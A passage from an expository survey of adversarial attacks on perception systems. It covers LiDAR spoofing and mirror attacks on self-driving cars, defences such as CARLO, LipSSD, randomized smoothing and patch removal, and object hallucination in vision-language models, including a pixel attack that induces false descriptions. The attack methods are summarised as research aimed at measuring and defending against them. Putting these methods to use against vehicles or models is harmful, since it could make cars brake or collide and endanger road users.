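where $O$ is a cell's objectness, $P$ its confidence, and $M$ a weight that is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle. As with the Creation Attack, both scores have to rise in the same place. Ordinary gradient steps often got stuck, because the loss was bumpy at small scales and nearly flat at large ones. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate, over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points it reached about 75%.

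Cao and colleagues produced the false points indoors on a VLP-16 scanner and merged them into 300 frames that a different scanner had recorded on roads in California. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car. When they reused the points from a successful attack unchanged in the next 15 frames, or about 1.5 seconds, the attack still worked more than 75% of the time on average.

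Apollo's grid made the attack easier because it loses much of the height information that would separate false points from ordinary reflections off the road surface. In one case, the system clustered 20 false points with road reflections, producing an obstacle of 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. A real car could hardly brake that hard, at about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. The simulator carries out the planned movement without modelling the car's physics, so the test shows the decision to brake but not what would happen on the road. In a second simulation, a false obstacle kept a car waiting at a traffic light after the light turned green. Cao and colleagues did not test whether anyone could keep a laser aimed at a moving car.

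### Why so few points were enough

A real car at that distance has around 2,000 points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, asked why a detector would report a car from only 60. They suspected that detectors had learned to recognise cars with few points without learning that such cars should be partly hidden or far away. To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. They did the same with 100 cars that were more than 30 metres away. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected every one of the moved cars, nearly always with a confidence within 10% of the original.

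A nearby car with nothing in front of it cannot physically look like a hidden or distant car in the scanner data, but the detectors did not rule this out. An attacker could therefore copy the points of a hidden or distant car, without optimisation or access to the model. With more than 60 points, this succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, but 20 patterns that the 2019 method had optimised for Apollo all failed on the other two. These results also come from false points inserted into recorded data, and Sun and colleagues did only preliminary tests with a laser.

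More accurate versions of the detectors were easier to attack, which fits the explanation, because a detector that finds more hidden cars also accepts more false ones. Training with false cars reduced the attack's success rate on PointPillars only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and it lowered the detector's accuracy on heavily hidden real cars by over 10%.

Sun and colleagues proposed to check the contradiction directly. Their program, CARLO, takes each box that the detector reports and counts the points in the directions that the box covers:

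$$g=\frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{before}}+N_{\text{inside}}+N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

A solid car stops nearly all the pulses, so few points lie behind it. Suppose the scanner sends 2,000 pulses towards a box and gets a return from each. If 60 are false points inside the box and 1,940 come from the road and buildings behind it, then $g$, the share of points behind the box, is 97%. In doubtful cases, CARLO also measures how much of the box is empty space that pulses have crossed. This second check is more reliable but slower. The two checks together take about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

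CARLO cut the attacks' average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false, and the few real cars among them were at least 40 metres away. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the check and tries to make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space in it. This attack failed, but the attacker could only move or rotate the points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box.

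Their other remedy was a redesigned network that first evaluates each point from the scanner's viewpoint, where gaps in an object are easy to see. It lowered the attack success rate to 2.3%, but it required retraining and slightly reduced accuracy.

The main weakness of both results is that they assume an attacker can add at most 200 points. CARLO works because most pulses pass through a sparse false car. If the attacker could overwrite nearly all the returns from that direction, few points would remain behind the box, and $g$ would look normal.

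### Newer scanners and moving cars

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues soon exceeded that limit in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). They placed more than 6,000 false points in the data of a VLP-16 scanner, enough to draw a recognisable car, a person or a line of text. They found that an attacker who can place that many points no longer needs a weakness in the detector. The false car has the shape and density of a real one, so the detector correctly interprets false data from the scanner.

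However, they could place a chosen shape on only one of nine scanners, the VLP-16. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses. If the attacker's guess at the timing is off by 20 nanoseconds, the false point moves by 3 metres, and errors of that size scatter the points meant to form a car. Some models also use pulse fingerprinting, which appears to work by sending pulses in pairs with a changing gap and rejecting returns with the wrong gap. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring scanners from interfering with each other, not to protect against attackers.

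Sato and colleagues warn that these features may protect less than people expected. An attacker who cannot choose the shape of a false object may still add scattered points. Hiding a real object does not require exact timing, since a rapid stream of pulses can displace the genuine returns.

All these injection tests used a stationary scanner. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), another group had injected thousands of points while the attacker and the target were both driving, but at similar speeds, so the target hardly moved relative to the laser. Some of the researchers from the nine-scanner study then built a system that tracks a car from the roadside. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this system on a private road against a car approaching at 60 km/h. The attack placed a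 false wall in front of the car, which carried a VLP-32c, another older scanner with a fixed firing sequence.

| Distance from the car to the false wall | Average number of false points | Width of the wall in the scanner's view |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

At 25 metres, 10.4 degrees spans about 4.5 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. The wall was densest just before the car came within its braking distance of 20 metres. But the table lists the number of points, not detections, and no driving software controlled the car in this test.

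In a separate test, a small experimental vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system, drove at 15 km/h towards a false wall, stopped in front of it and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The detector grouped nearby points into obstacles without a neural network, so the stop doesn't depend on the weakness that Sun's group found. Sato and colleagues do not give a success rate for this test. They expect varied pulse timing to defeat the attack, and they note that commercial robotaxis may have other protections.

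*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because the attacker must aim and time the laser precisely and keep it on the sensor continuously. The test at 60 km/h shows that a well-equipped group can do this on a straight private road, though the group calls its system costly.

### Mirrors

Some attacks on a scanner need no laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference that disturbs the scanner's internal circuits. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used ordinary flat mirrors, which create false points by reflecting the scanner's own pulses.

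A pulse that hits a mirror travels on to some other surface and returns by the same route. The scanner assumes that the pulse went straight, so it records a point in the direction of the mirror at a distance of

$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{\text{scanner to mirror}}+d_{\text{mirror to surface}}.$$

If the mirror is 5 metres away and the surface is 3 metres from the mirror, the false point appears 8 metres away, behind the mirror. Varying the pulse timing does not prevent this, because the scanner measures the delay from its own pulse. A pulse fingerprint would not reveal the attack either, because the returning pulse has the right one.

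Yahia and colleagues put 30-centimetre square mirrors at the edge of a junction in a closed car park. A real car running Autoware approached at 8 km/h, using a modern 128-line scanner and the neural detector CenterPoint. With two mirrors, the system reported an unknown object with low confidence. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74%.

They then let Autoware drive the car towards the six-mirror array, with a safety driver on board. The angle of the mirrors determined when the car stopped. At 30 degrees, the false car appeared suddenly at close range near the end of the turn, and the real car made an emergency stop. At 45 degrees, it stopped partway through the turn, and at 60 degrees, it stopped before the turn began. In the published example at 60 degrees, the car stopped even though the system had labelled the obstacle only "unknown".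 An attacker who wants a car to brake may therefore not need the system to assign the false obstacle to any particular class.

The paper reports that the car stopped in every successful attack, but not how many attempts succeeded. The rear-end collisions happened only in a simulator, where a program inserted false points using formulas fitted to the outdoor measurements. The simulated car braked from about 25 km/h, and the car behind hit it in all three mirror arrangements listed. The collisions also depend on how the second car was programmed to keep its distance. The real tests at 8 km/h show that the attack can cause a false detection and make the car stop, but they provide little evidence about collisions in traffic.

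### What a second sensor adds

Both Autoware tests used obstacles found in scanner data, so they do not show what would have happened if the system had required a camera to confirm them. A camera would probably have found no wall on the private road and no second car at the junction. Miller's argument therefore also applies in reverse, since a camera can expose a false obstacle in the scanner's data. Cao and colleagues thought that combining sensors in this way, called sensor fusion, could make attacks much harder, as long as most of the sensors work correctly.

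How much harder it is to fool several sensors than one depends on the rule for combining their detections. Suppose that on a dark road a camera detects a real pedestrian 80% of the time, a laser scanner 95% and a radar 70%, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Real pedestrians missed | Sensors an attacker has to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.3% | 1 |
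| At least two must agree | 7.9% | 2 |
| All three must agree | 46.8% | 3 |

The rule that misses the fewest people is also the easiest to attack. A designer can choose a stricter rule for small, distant obstacles than for a large one directly ahead, but cannot eliminate the conflict between detecting people and resisting attacks.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a car whose sensors disagree could slow down until the conflict is resolved, but they did not build this check. They also tried a thermal camera, and in its images the spot where the false car appeared was no warmer than the ground around it. The lack of heat is useful evidence that a detected pedestrian, or a car with a running engine, is not real. The evidence is weaker for objects that might be as cold as the road even if they were real, and hot weather reduces the contrast further.

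A camera and a laser scanner can also agree on a false obstacle, because the camera gives an object's direction but only a rough idea of its distance. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, false laser points 10 metres ahead in the same direction fall inside that car's box in the picture. A rule that checks only whether the camera also reports a car there would accept them, even though only the laser scanner was fooled. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes an earlier method, the Frustum attack, that exploits this kind of consistency, in which the type of object matches across the sensors but the scene is physically implausible.

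Many systems combine camera and laser data without an explicit vote. In early fusion, the program projects each laser point onto the camera picture, attaches the visual features found there to the point, and passes everything to one network, which learns how much weight to give each source. Sun and colleagues tested two networks that combined a view from above with a view from the scanner's position. The scanner's view contained the evidence against a sparse false car, but the networks relied mainly on the view from above, and the attack worked as well as it did on an ordinary detector. Both views came from the same scanner, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a camera would help, but it does show that adding informative data doesn't stop the attack if the network gives that data little weight.

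An attacker can also try to target the camera and the laser scanner at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom*, published in April 2026, added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera data of 400 KITTI scenes and a matching group of points to the laser data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object of the right class in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The false car succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes and the false pedestrian in 166 of 200, or 85.5% overall. The average confidence was 0.75 for the detected cars and 0.56 for the detected pedestrians.

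These figures do not show that coordinating the changes to the picture and the laser points mattered. The paper reports no test with the false points alone, and PointPillars, the detector at the end of its pipeline, can find cars from laser data alone. The inserted objects also came from real scenes, so a good detector ought to recognise most of them. A fair test would compare four versions of each scene: one unchanged, one with only the picture changed, one with only the points changed, and one with both changed.

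The experiment also used no laser, projector or vehicle, so it left out the hardest part of the attack. On a road, the attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and scanner are aligned, and keep two signals on the same spot while the car moves. If the scanner turns ten times a second, a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres during each turn. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder, if the fusion rule requires the two sensors to agree on where the object is.

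## Defences against false detections

An attack on a defence can fail because the defence works or because the attack was the wrong one to use. In January 2018 a leading machine-learning conference announced that it had accepted 11 papers on resisting or detecting adversarial attacks. Three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a web page claiming to have broken seven of them (Simonite, 2018, *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, Wired).

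*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) analyses nine defences of image classifiers. It leaves out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attacks. Its attacks broke six of the nine completely and one partly, using changes no larger than each defence was supposed to withstand. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, although the test that gave 15% allowed changes only about half as large.

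### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The seven broken defences all spoiled the gradient, which most attacks follow. This stops those attacks without making the network's decisions any more stable. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the detector processes the picture. A slight change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. The attack stalls, as it would with the step in Eykholt's printed formula, but the network is as easy to mislead as before.

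An attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. Write $g$ for the rounding and $f$ for the network. The attacker runs the picture through both, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The approximation is good enough because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. To attack defences that alter the picture at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations, the same method that had produced the turtle labelled as a rifle.

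They also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so failure means the search got stuck. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

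The patch defences that Zheng and colleagues compared have the same problem. When they designed attacks for each defence, some defences failed easily and others held up fairly well. They attribute the resistance of one, PAD, to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through the large model it uses to find patches, and the resistance of another, DIFFender, to its randomness. The 2018 defences had seemed to work for similar reasons, so a better attack may well break both PAD and DIFFender. The case for two others, Zmask and Jedi, is stronger because they look for features that a patch needs in order to work, and a patch without those features is a weaker attack.

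### Limiting how far the output can move

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limited how strongly the detector itself can react to a change in the picture. They rebuilt SSD so that most of it obeys a bound of the form

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every picture $x$ and every change $\delta$. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant.

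A colour picture 300 pixels square has 270,000 values between 0 and 1. Changing each by 1/255 gives $\delta$ a length of $\sqrt{270{,}000}/255$, or about 2.0. If $L$ is 1, no raw score can change by more than about 2.0, and the gap between two scores can't shrink by more than about 2.9. SSD compares the score of each class with a score for background. If background leads by 5 on an empty stretch of road, no change of this size can make SSD report a car there, but if it leads by only 1, the bound doesn't rule that out. A setting in the training loss controls how wide these gaps become, and wider gaps make the detector more robust but less accurate.

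The bound comes from the individual layers. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix, which can stretch a change by at most a certain factor, and the factors of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch by 1.5 can enlarge a change 58 times, while ten layers with a factor of 1 can't enlarge it at all. Shrinking is also a problem, because a signal halved by ten layers in a row keeps only a thousandth of its strength, and training needs that signal. Lébé and colleagues therefore push all the stretching factors of a matrix $M$ towards 1 by repeating the step

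$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}M-\tfrac{1}{2}MM^{\top}M.$$

This turns a factor of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The program recomputes the matrices this way throughout training, so the network can't move away from the limit. Training takes about twice as long as usual, but the finished detector runs at normal speed.

The bound doesn't cover the part of the detector that positions the boxes, which Lébé and colleagues left unconstrained, and one other layer has a factor of 3. They offer no proof about the final list of boxes and instead tested the detector with white-box attacks, including TOG's fabrication attack. The table shows mAP with and without that attack. SLipSSD is a looser version that gives up some robustness for accuracy.

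| Pictures | Length of change | Standard SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | 78.7% → 1.9% | 65.1% → 24.1% | 56.6% → 41.4% |
| KITTI, driving | 1 | 79.8% → 21.1% | 80.0% → 66.5% | 76.8% → 74.0% |
| LARD, runways | 1 | 95.1% → 4.3% | 95.4% → 34.8% | 94.8% → 45.8% |

Without an attack, LipSSD's accuracy is 22 points below the standard detector's on Pascal VOC, but 3 points below on driving pictures (KITTI) and 0.3 below on runway pictures (LARD). The losses are smaller on KITTI and LARD because the tasks are easier, with three classes in this test for KITTI and one for LARD, compared with 20 for Pascal VOC. The researchers applied the same idea to another detector, FCOS. On runway pictures, the constrained version scored 87.7% under the fabrication attack, compared with 7.5% for the standard version. Without an attack, the constrained version scored about 8 points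 lower than the standard one.

These are good results against very small changes. The driving and runway pictures were 1,024 pixels square, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by about a seventh of 1/255. TOG's original limit of 8/255 on every value would allow a length of about 56. When Lébé and colleagues raised the length to 3 on the driving pictures, LipSSD fell to 46.3% and the standard SSD to 5.7%. A sticker that covers 100 by 100 pixels and changes each value there by 0.3 makes a change of length about 52, so the bound guarantees almost nothing against stickers.

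The scores are also mAP, which doesn't count the false objects that remained. Lébé and colleagues also examined the fabrication perturbations themselves. Those that worked on the standard SSD were mostly unstructured, while those that worked on LipSSD were more organised and tended to follow the shapes of the target object, such as car-like structures in the driving pictures and runway-like ones in the others. If this held generally, an attacker would have to draw something like a car to make the detector report one, so the attack would resemble a projected picture more than an abstract sticker. The evidence is a handful of published examples, and the researchers say that it doesn't amount to a formal statement about all perturbations. Zhang and colleagues had also seen rough outlines of the target in universal perturbations made for ordinary detectors, so the effect may not be limited to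 constrained detectors.

### Adversarial training

A detector can also learn from altered pictures, as Sitawarin's sign classifier did. Lébé and colleagues trained a standard SSD this way, using attacks on its class labels and box positions, and tested it with the fabrication attack, which was not used in training. On Pascal VOC, the training raised mAP under the fabrication attack, with a change of length 5, from 0.7% to 32.6%, but lowered mAP without an attack from 78.7% to 64.1%.

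Some of the protection therefore carried over to a kind of attack that the detector had not been trained on. With the altered logos, adversarial training had also helped against starting pictures it did not include, though less. SLipSSD trained the same way scored 36.2% under the fabrication attack and 61.2% without an attack. That is a modest gain over adversarial training alone, and much better than SLipSSD without adversarial training, which scored 8.3%.

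The drop in score without an attack varies with the details of training. A version that also used batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, scored only 46.6% without an attack. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) put the drop from earlier adversarial training on the same collection at about 26 points.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training provides no proof that a detector will resist attack. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) obtained one in *Detection as Regression* by running the detector on 2,000 copies of each picture, each with different random noise. Their program removes most of the noise from each copy before running the detector, then sorts the boxes from all the copies into matching slots and reports the median position and class for each slot.

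A small change to the picture can't move the median far. If the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has a length below $\epsilon$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs:

$$\underline{p}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \overline{p}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used $\sigma=0.25$ and $\epsilon=0.36$, which gives the 7.5th and the 92.5th percentile. The program treats an empty slot as an infinitely large value. If fewer than 7.5% of the noisy copies put a box in a slot, the slot stays empty whatever the attacker does within the limit (leaving aside a small allowance for sampling error). That is a guarantee against a false detection.

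Many slots don't meet this condition. Chiang and colleagues measured the strength of the guarantee by certified precision, which is the number of boxes certain to stay correct divided by the largest number of boxes an attack could produce. On 500 COCO pictures, the smoothed YOLO v3 had a precision of 89.3% without an attack and a certified precision of 28.9%. The guarantee therefore still allows up to 71% of the reported boxes to be false under attack. Certified precision was 63.1% for changes shorter than 0.10 and 15.8% for changes up to 0.50.

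The true figures may be better than the guaranteed ones. When the researchers attacked the smoothed detector, its recall fell by only 1.1%, though recall measures missed objects, not false ones. The method is still far from practical, because it lowered average precision without an attack from 48.7% to about 32% and takes 2,000 times as much computation. The limit of 0.36 is also less than a fifth of the length of the change in the example where every value in a 300-pixel picture changed by the smallest possible step.

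### Finding and removing the patch

A sticker changes its part of the picture far more than these bounds allow, but it is confined to one place, so a defence can look for it and cover it up. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second program extends the marked area to a full square in case the network missed some pixels, and the detector then processes the picture with that square masked.

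On the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, this defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks, a direct measure of false detections, from 7.97% to 2.17%. The network was trained on patches from the same collection, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. In a separate test on COCO, Liu and colleagues optimised patches to raise the detector's overall loss, which lowered its mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%. The defence brought it back to 45.0% and did not change the score on images without patches.

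The second program is guaranteed to cover the entire patch as long as the marked area differs from the true patch by no more than a set share of pixels. But nothing guarantees that the network will mark the patch that accurately, and an attacker can design a patch that misleads this network as well. Liu and colleagues found their defence robust against such attacks, but Zheng and colleagues later found it easy to bypass.

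Natural-looking patches are also difficult for the defence. Against one such type, made to hide people, it left the detector's average precision unchanged at 73.5%, although the patch was not very effective to begin with. DiffSign's posters might also get past the defence because they look natural, but nobody in these studies tested them.

Removing patches can also remove real objects. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, PAD did well on image files, but on photographs of printed patches it often misidentified people as patches and covered them. A defence that sometimes hides pedestrians from the detector would be hard to justify in a car. PAD also took about 30 seconds per picture.

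### Why the proofs for patches cover only vanishing attacks

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark includes two patch defences with mathematical proofs, DetectorGuard and *ObjectSeeker* (2022). Both proofs cover only vanishing attacks, not attacks that add false boxes. *ObjectSeeker* masks parts of the picture to neutralise the patch, and can prove that the detector will always find certain objects. It improved on DetectorGuard by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points.

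DetectorGuard shows why false objects are harder to defend against than hidden ones. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each of the second network's outputs depends on only a small area of the picture, so a patch can affect only a limited number of them. If the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector reports nothing, the system raises an alarm. If only the ordinary detector reports an object, the system accepts it, even if the object is false.

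Xiang and Mittal's defence keeps boxes that its second network fails to confirm, so a false box on a wall gets through. They chose this rule because the second network misses many real objects, and dropping every unconfirmed box would drop those objects too. Even with a perfect ordinary detector, they could guarantee detection or an alarm for only 28.6% of the objects in Pascal VOC when the patch was far from the object, and for 8.3% when it was on the object.

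The mathematics also works in only one direction, limiting how far a patch can lower the total score but not how far it can raise it. Suppose the second network adds up the scores of 64 small areas on a real car, each worth 1, and a patch affects 16 of them. DetectorGuard doesn't allow negative scores, so the patch can at most reduce its 16 areas to zero, and the total stays at 48 or more. On an empty wall all the scores are zero, but the design doesn't stop a patch from raising its 16 areas to any value. A real object usually extends beyond the patch, so some evidence of it remains untouched, whereas a false object may consist only of the patch.

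Xiang and Mittal give a more practical reason for their choice. They regard vanishing as the most fundamental attack because a second classifier can check a reported object, but no later step can recover one that the detector never reported. They suggest using such a classifier against false detections, as an empirical defence without a proof. It should work when the patch fills only a small part of the false box. When the box fits the patch closely, the classifier may accept it, which they consider acceptable because a patch has no correct label. This would not be acceptable for the stickers on the cupboard, because the whole aim of that attack was to make the detector draw a box exactly around a sticker and label it "stop sign".

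### Fewer false objects, more missed ones

The simplest defence is to raise the detection threshold. Without an attack, Chiang and colleagues' smoothed detector had a precision of 60.3% and a recall of 37.9% at a threshold of 0.1, compared with 91.9% and 20.9% at 0.8. In a collection with 1,000 real objects, the higher threshold would reduce false reports from about 249 to 18, but it would also reduce the number of real objects found from 379 to 209. An attacker who optimises confidence, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with their logos, can often still pass the higher threshold.

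Another option is to require agreement between frames. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second. It finds a certain real object in 90% of frames, it reports a certain false object by ordinary error in 5%, and it reports an attacker's sticker in 79%, the best rate of the Creation Attack. If the frames are independent, the chance of a report after five frames follows from the binomial distribution:

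$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p^i(1-p)^{5-i},$$

where $p$ is the rate per frame and $k$ the number of frames that must agree.

| Rule | Ordinary error reported | Sticker reported | Real object missed | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 5% | 79% | 10% | none |
| 3 of 5 frames | 0.1% | 93% | 0.9% | 0.2 s |
| 4 of 5 frames | 0.003% | 72% | 8% | 0.3 s |
| 5 of 5 frames | under 0.0001% | 31% | 41% | 0.4 s |

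Requiring a detection in three frames out of five handles both ordinary errors and real objects better than relying on a single frame. It adds a delay of only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. But it makes the sticker more successful, because any attack that works in most frames meets a majority requirement. The strictest rule stops the sticker about two times in three, but it also misses the real object in 41% of cases. The system may still detect that object in later frames, but the car will be closer by then.

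Assuming that frames are independent makes the rules look better than they are, because a sticker that works in one frame will usually work in the next. If the detector reports a weaker sticker in 25 of 100 frames, and those frames are scattered at random, the chance of five in a row is about 7%. If the 25 frames form a single block, perhaps because the sticker works only at a certain distance, five in a row are certain. A universal perturbation added to every frame also benefits from this repetition, and attackers who optimise over many views are in effect optimising for it.

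Detectors can miss an object for many frames in a row. A pedestrian behind a parked van may go undetected for a full second, and a rule that requires agreement between frames then adds its own delay after the pedestrian steps out. Such a rule is therefore most useful against errors that come and go between frames, which include many of the detector's own mistakes. Against an adversarial pattern that persists, a system needs evidence that the pattern doesn't affect, such as the depth of the scene or a second sensor.

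## Vision-language models that describe objects not in the picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction, and answers in words. Its answers sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, even when nobody has tampered with the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured this error in the captioning programs of the time, which wrote one sentence about each picture.

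### Counting absent objects

Their measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

One program generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture with no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is absent from the picture, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 1/3. Another program's caption mentioned only a woman talking on a cell phone. Across the two captions, one of the five objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 20%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%.

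The measure covers only COCO's 80 classes. An object counts as present if the COCO annotators outlined it or a person mentioned it in a reference caption. Using only one of these sources made the hallucination rates too high, partly because people use "table" for many things that the annotators did not outline as a "dining table".

Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The usual caption quality scores did not reliably penalise these errors. Under CIDEr, one of these scores, a caption that mentioned a bench that was not there scored 0.87, while the correct caption scored 0.54. Training a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr increased the share of its captions that mentioned absent objects from 8.4% to 13.6%.

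### Expectations learned from language

One captioning program described a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but the picture contained no fork. To trace such errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more programs. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and for this picture it gave bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted each word from the preceding words alone, and it gave "fork", "spoon" and "bowl" as likely final words of the caption. The captioning programs that mentioned more absent objects tended to make errors that matched the second program's predictions. The most common false object was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top".

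A vision-language model also writes its answer one word at a time. For a picture $x$ and a question $q$, the probability of an answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,x,\,q).$$

A vision-language model computes the probability of each word from the picture and the words before it, without an objectness score. For "fork" to appear, it only has to be a likely next word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a". YOLO's training pushes objectness towards zero where there is no object, so a false box starts from a low score. In a description, the earlier words can make a false object more likely from the start. One error can also lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues found captions that mentioned a cat that was not in the picture and then a chair that was not there either.

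### The base rate in newer models

Measured hallucination rates for the same model vary widely between tests. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the attack research. On one test, 27.9% of the objects the model mentioned were absent from the picture, and 52.7% of its responses mentioned at least one absent object. On a second test, its CHAIR score was 8.4%. Further training cut the share of affected responses on the first test to 4.3%. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports a CHAIR$_i$ of 10.0% for LLaVA-1.5 after applying its own countermeasure, and 14.2% for another older model, InstructBLIP.

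*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports a CHAIR$_i$ of 3% and a CHAIR$_s$ of 3.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model. Longer descriptions give more opportunities for error. If each mentioned object is absent with probability $r$, independently of the others, a description of $n$ objects contains at least one absent object with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. For $r = 3\%$ and $n = 10$, this probability is 26%.

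Another common test, POPE, consists of 27,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. According to *Mask What Matters* (2026), other researchers had to correct wrong labels and remove ambiguous cases in the part based on COCO. Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.7 out of 100 on POPE.

Questions about several pictures at once are much harder. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% of questions correctly and GPT-5 63.1%, while 29 models averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. The scores measure accuracy on a deliberately difficult test, not the share of objects mentioned by a model that are absent.

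### An attack on attention

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make vision-language models produce false statements more often by slightly changing every pixel of a picture. For each new word, a model calculates how much weight, called attention, to give to the parts of the picture, the question and the words it has already written. Sometimes a comma or an article such as "the" receives a large share of the attention from all later words. Wang and colleagues call this an attention sink, and found that the text after a sink matched the picture less well than the text before it.

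Their attack tries to create such sinks. At each step, the model describes the current picture. The program then finds the word $k$ in the description whose internal numbers $h_k$ are most similar to $\bar h$, the average for the picture and the question. It changes the picture by an amount $\delta$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{att}}+\alpha\max\!\big(0,\;\sigma-\cos(h_k,\bar h)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every pixel value}.$$

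$L_{\text{att}}$ falls as attention from later words to word $k$ increases. The second term makes $h_k$ more similar to $\bar h$ until the similarity reaches a set level $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The objective does not specify an object, so the attacker cannot choose which absent objects the model will describe. The limit $\epsilon$ was 2/255, 5/255 or 8/255, the last of which is also TOG's limit.

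GPT-4 checked each sentence of the descriptions against human annotations of the picture. The table gives the share of sentences with a false statement. For random noise and the attack, it shows results for the highest of the three strengths.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
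| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

The attack added 5 to 6 percentage points to rates that were already above 50%. For LLaVA-1.5 at the strongest setting, the average number of false sentences per description rose from 2.68 to 2.92. On MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, random noise produced much of the same increase.

These rates also count wrong attributes and relationships, so they don't show how many absent objects the attack added. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 first mentioned a false object, a cup, and later mislabelled the man at the table as a woman.

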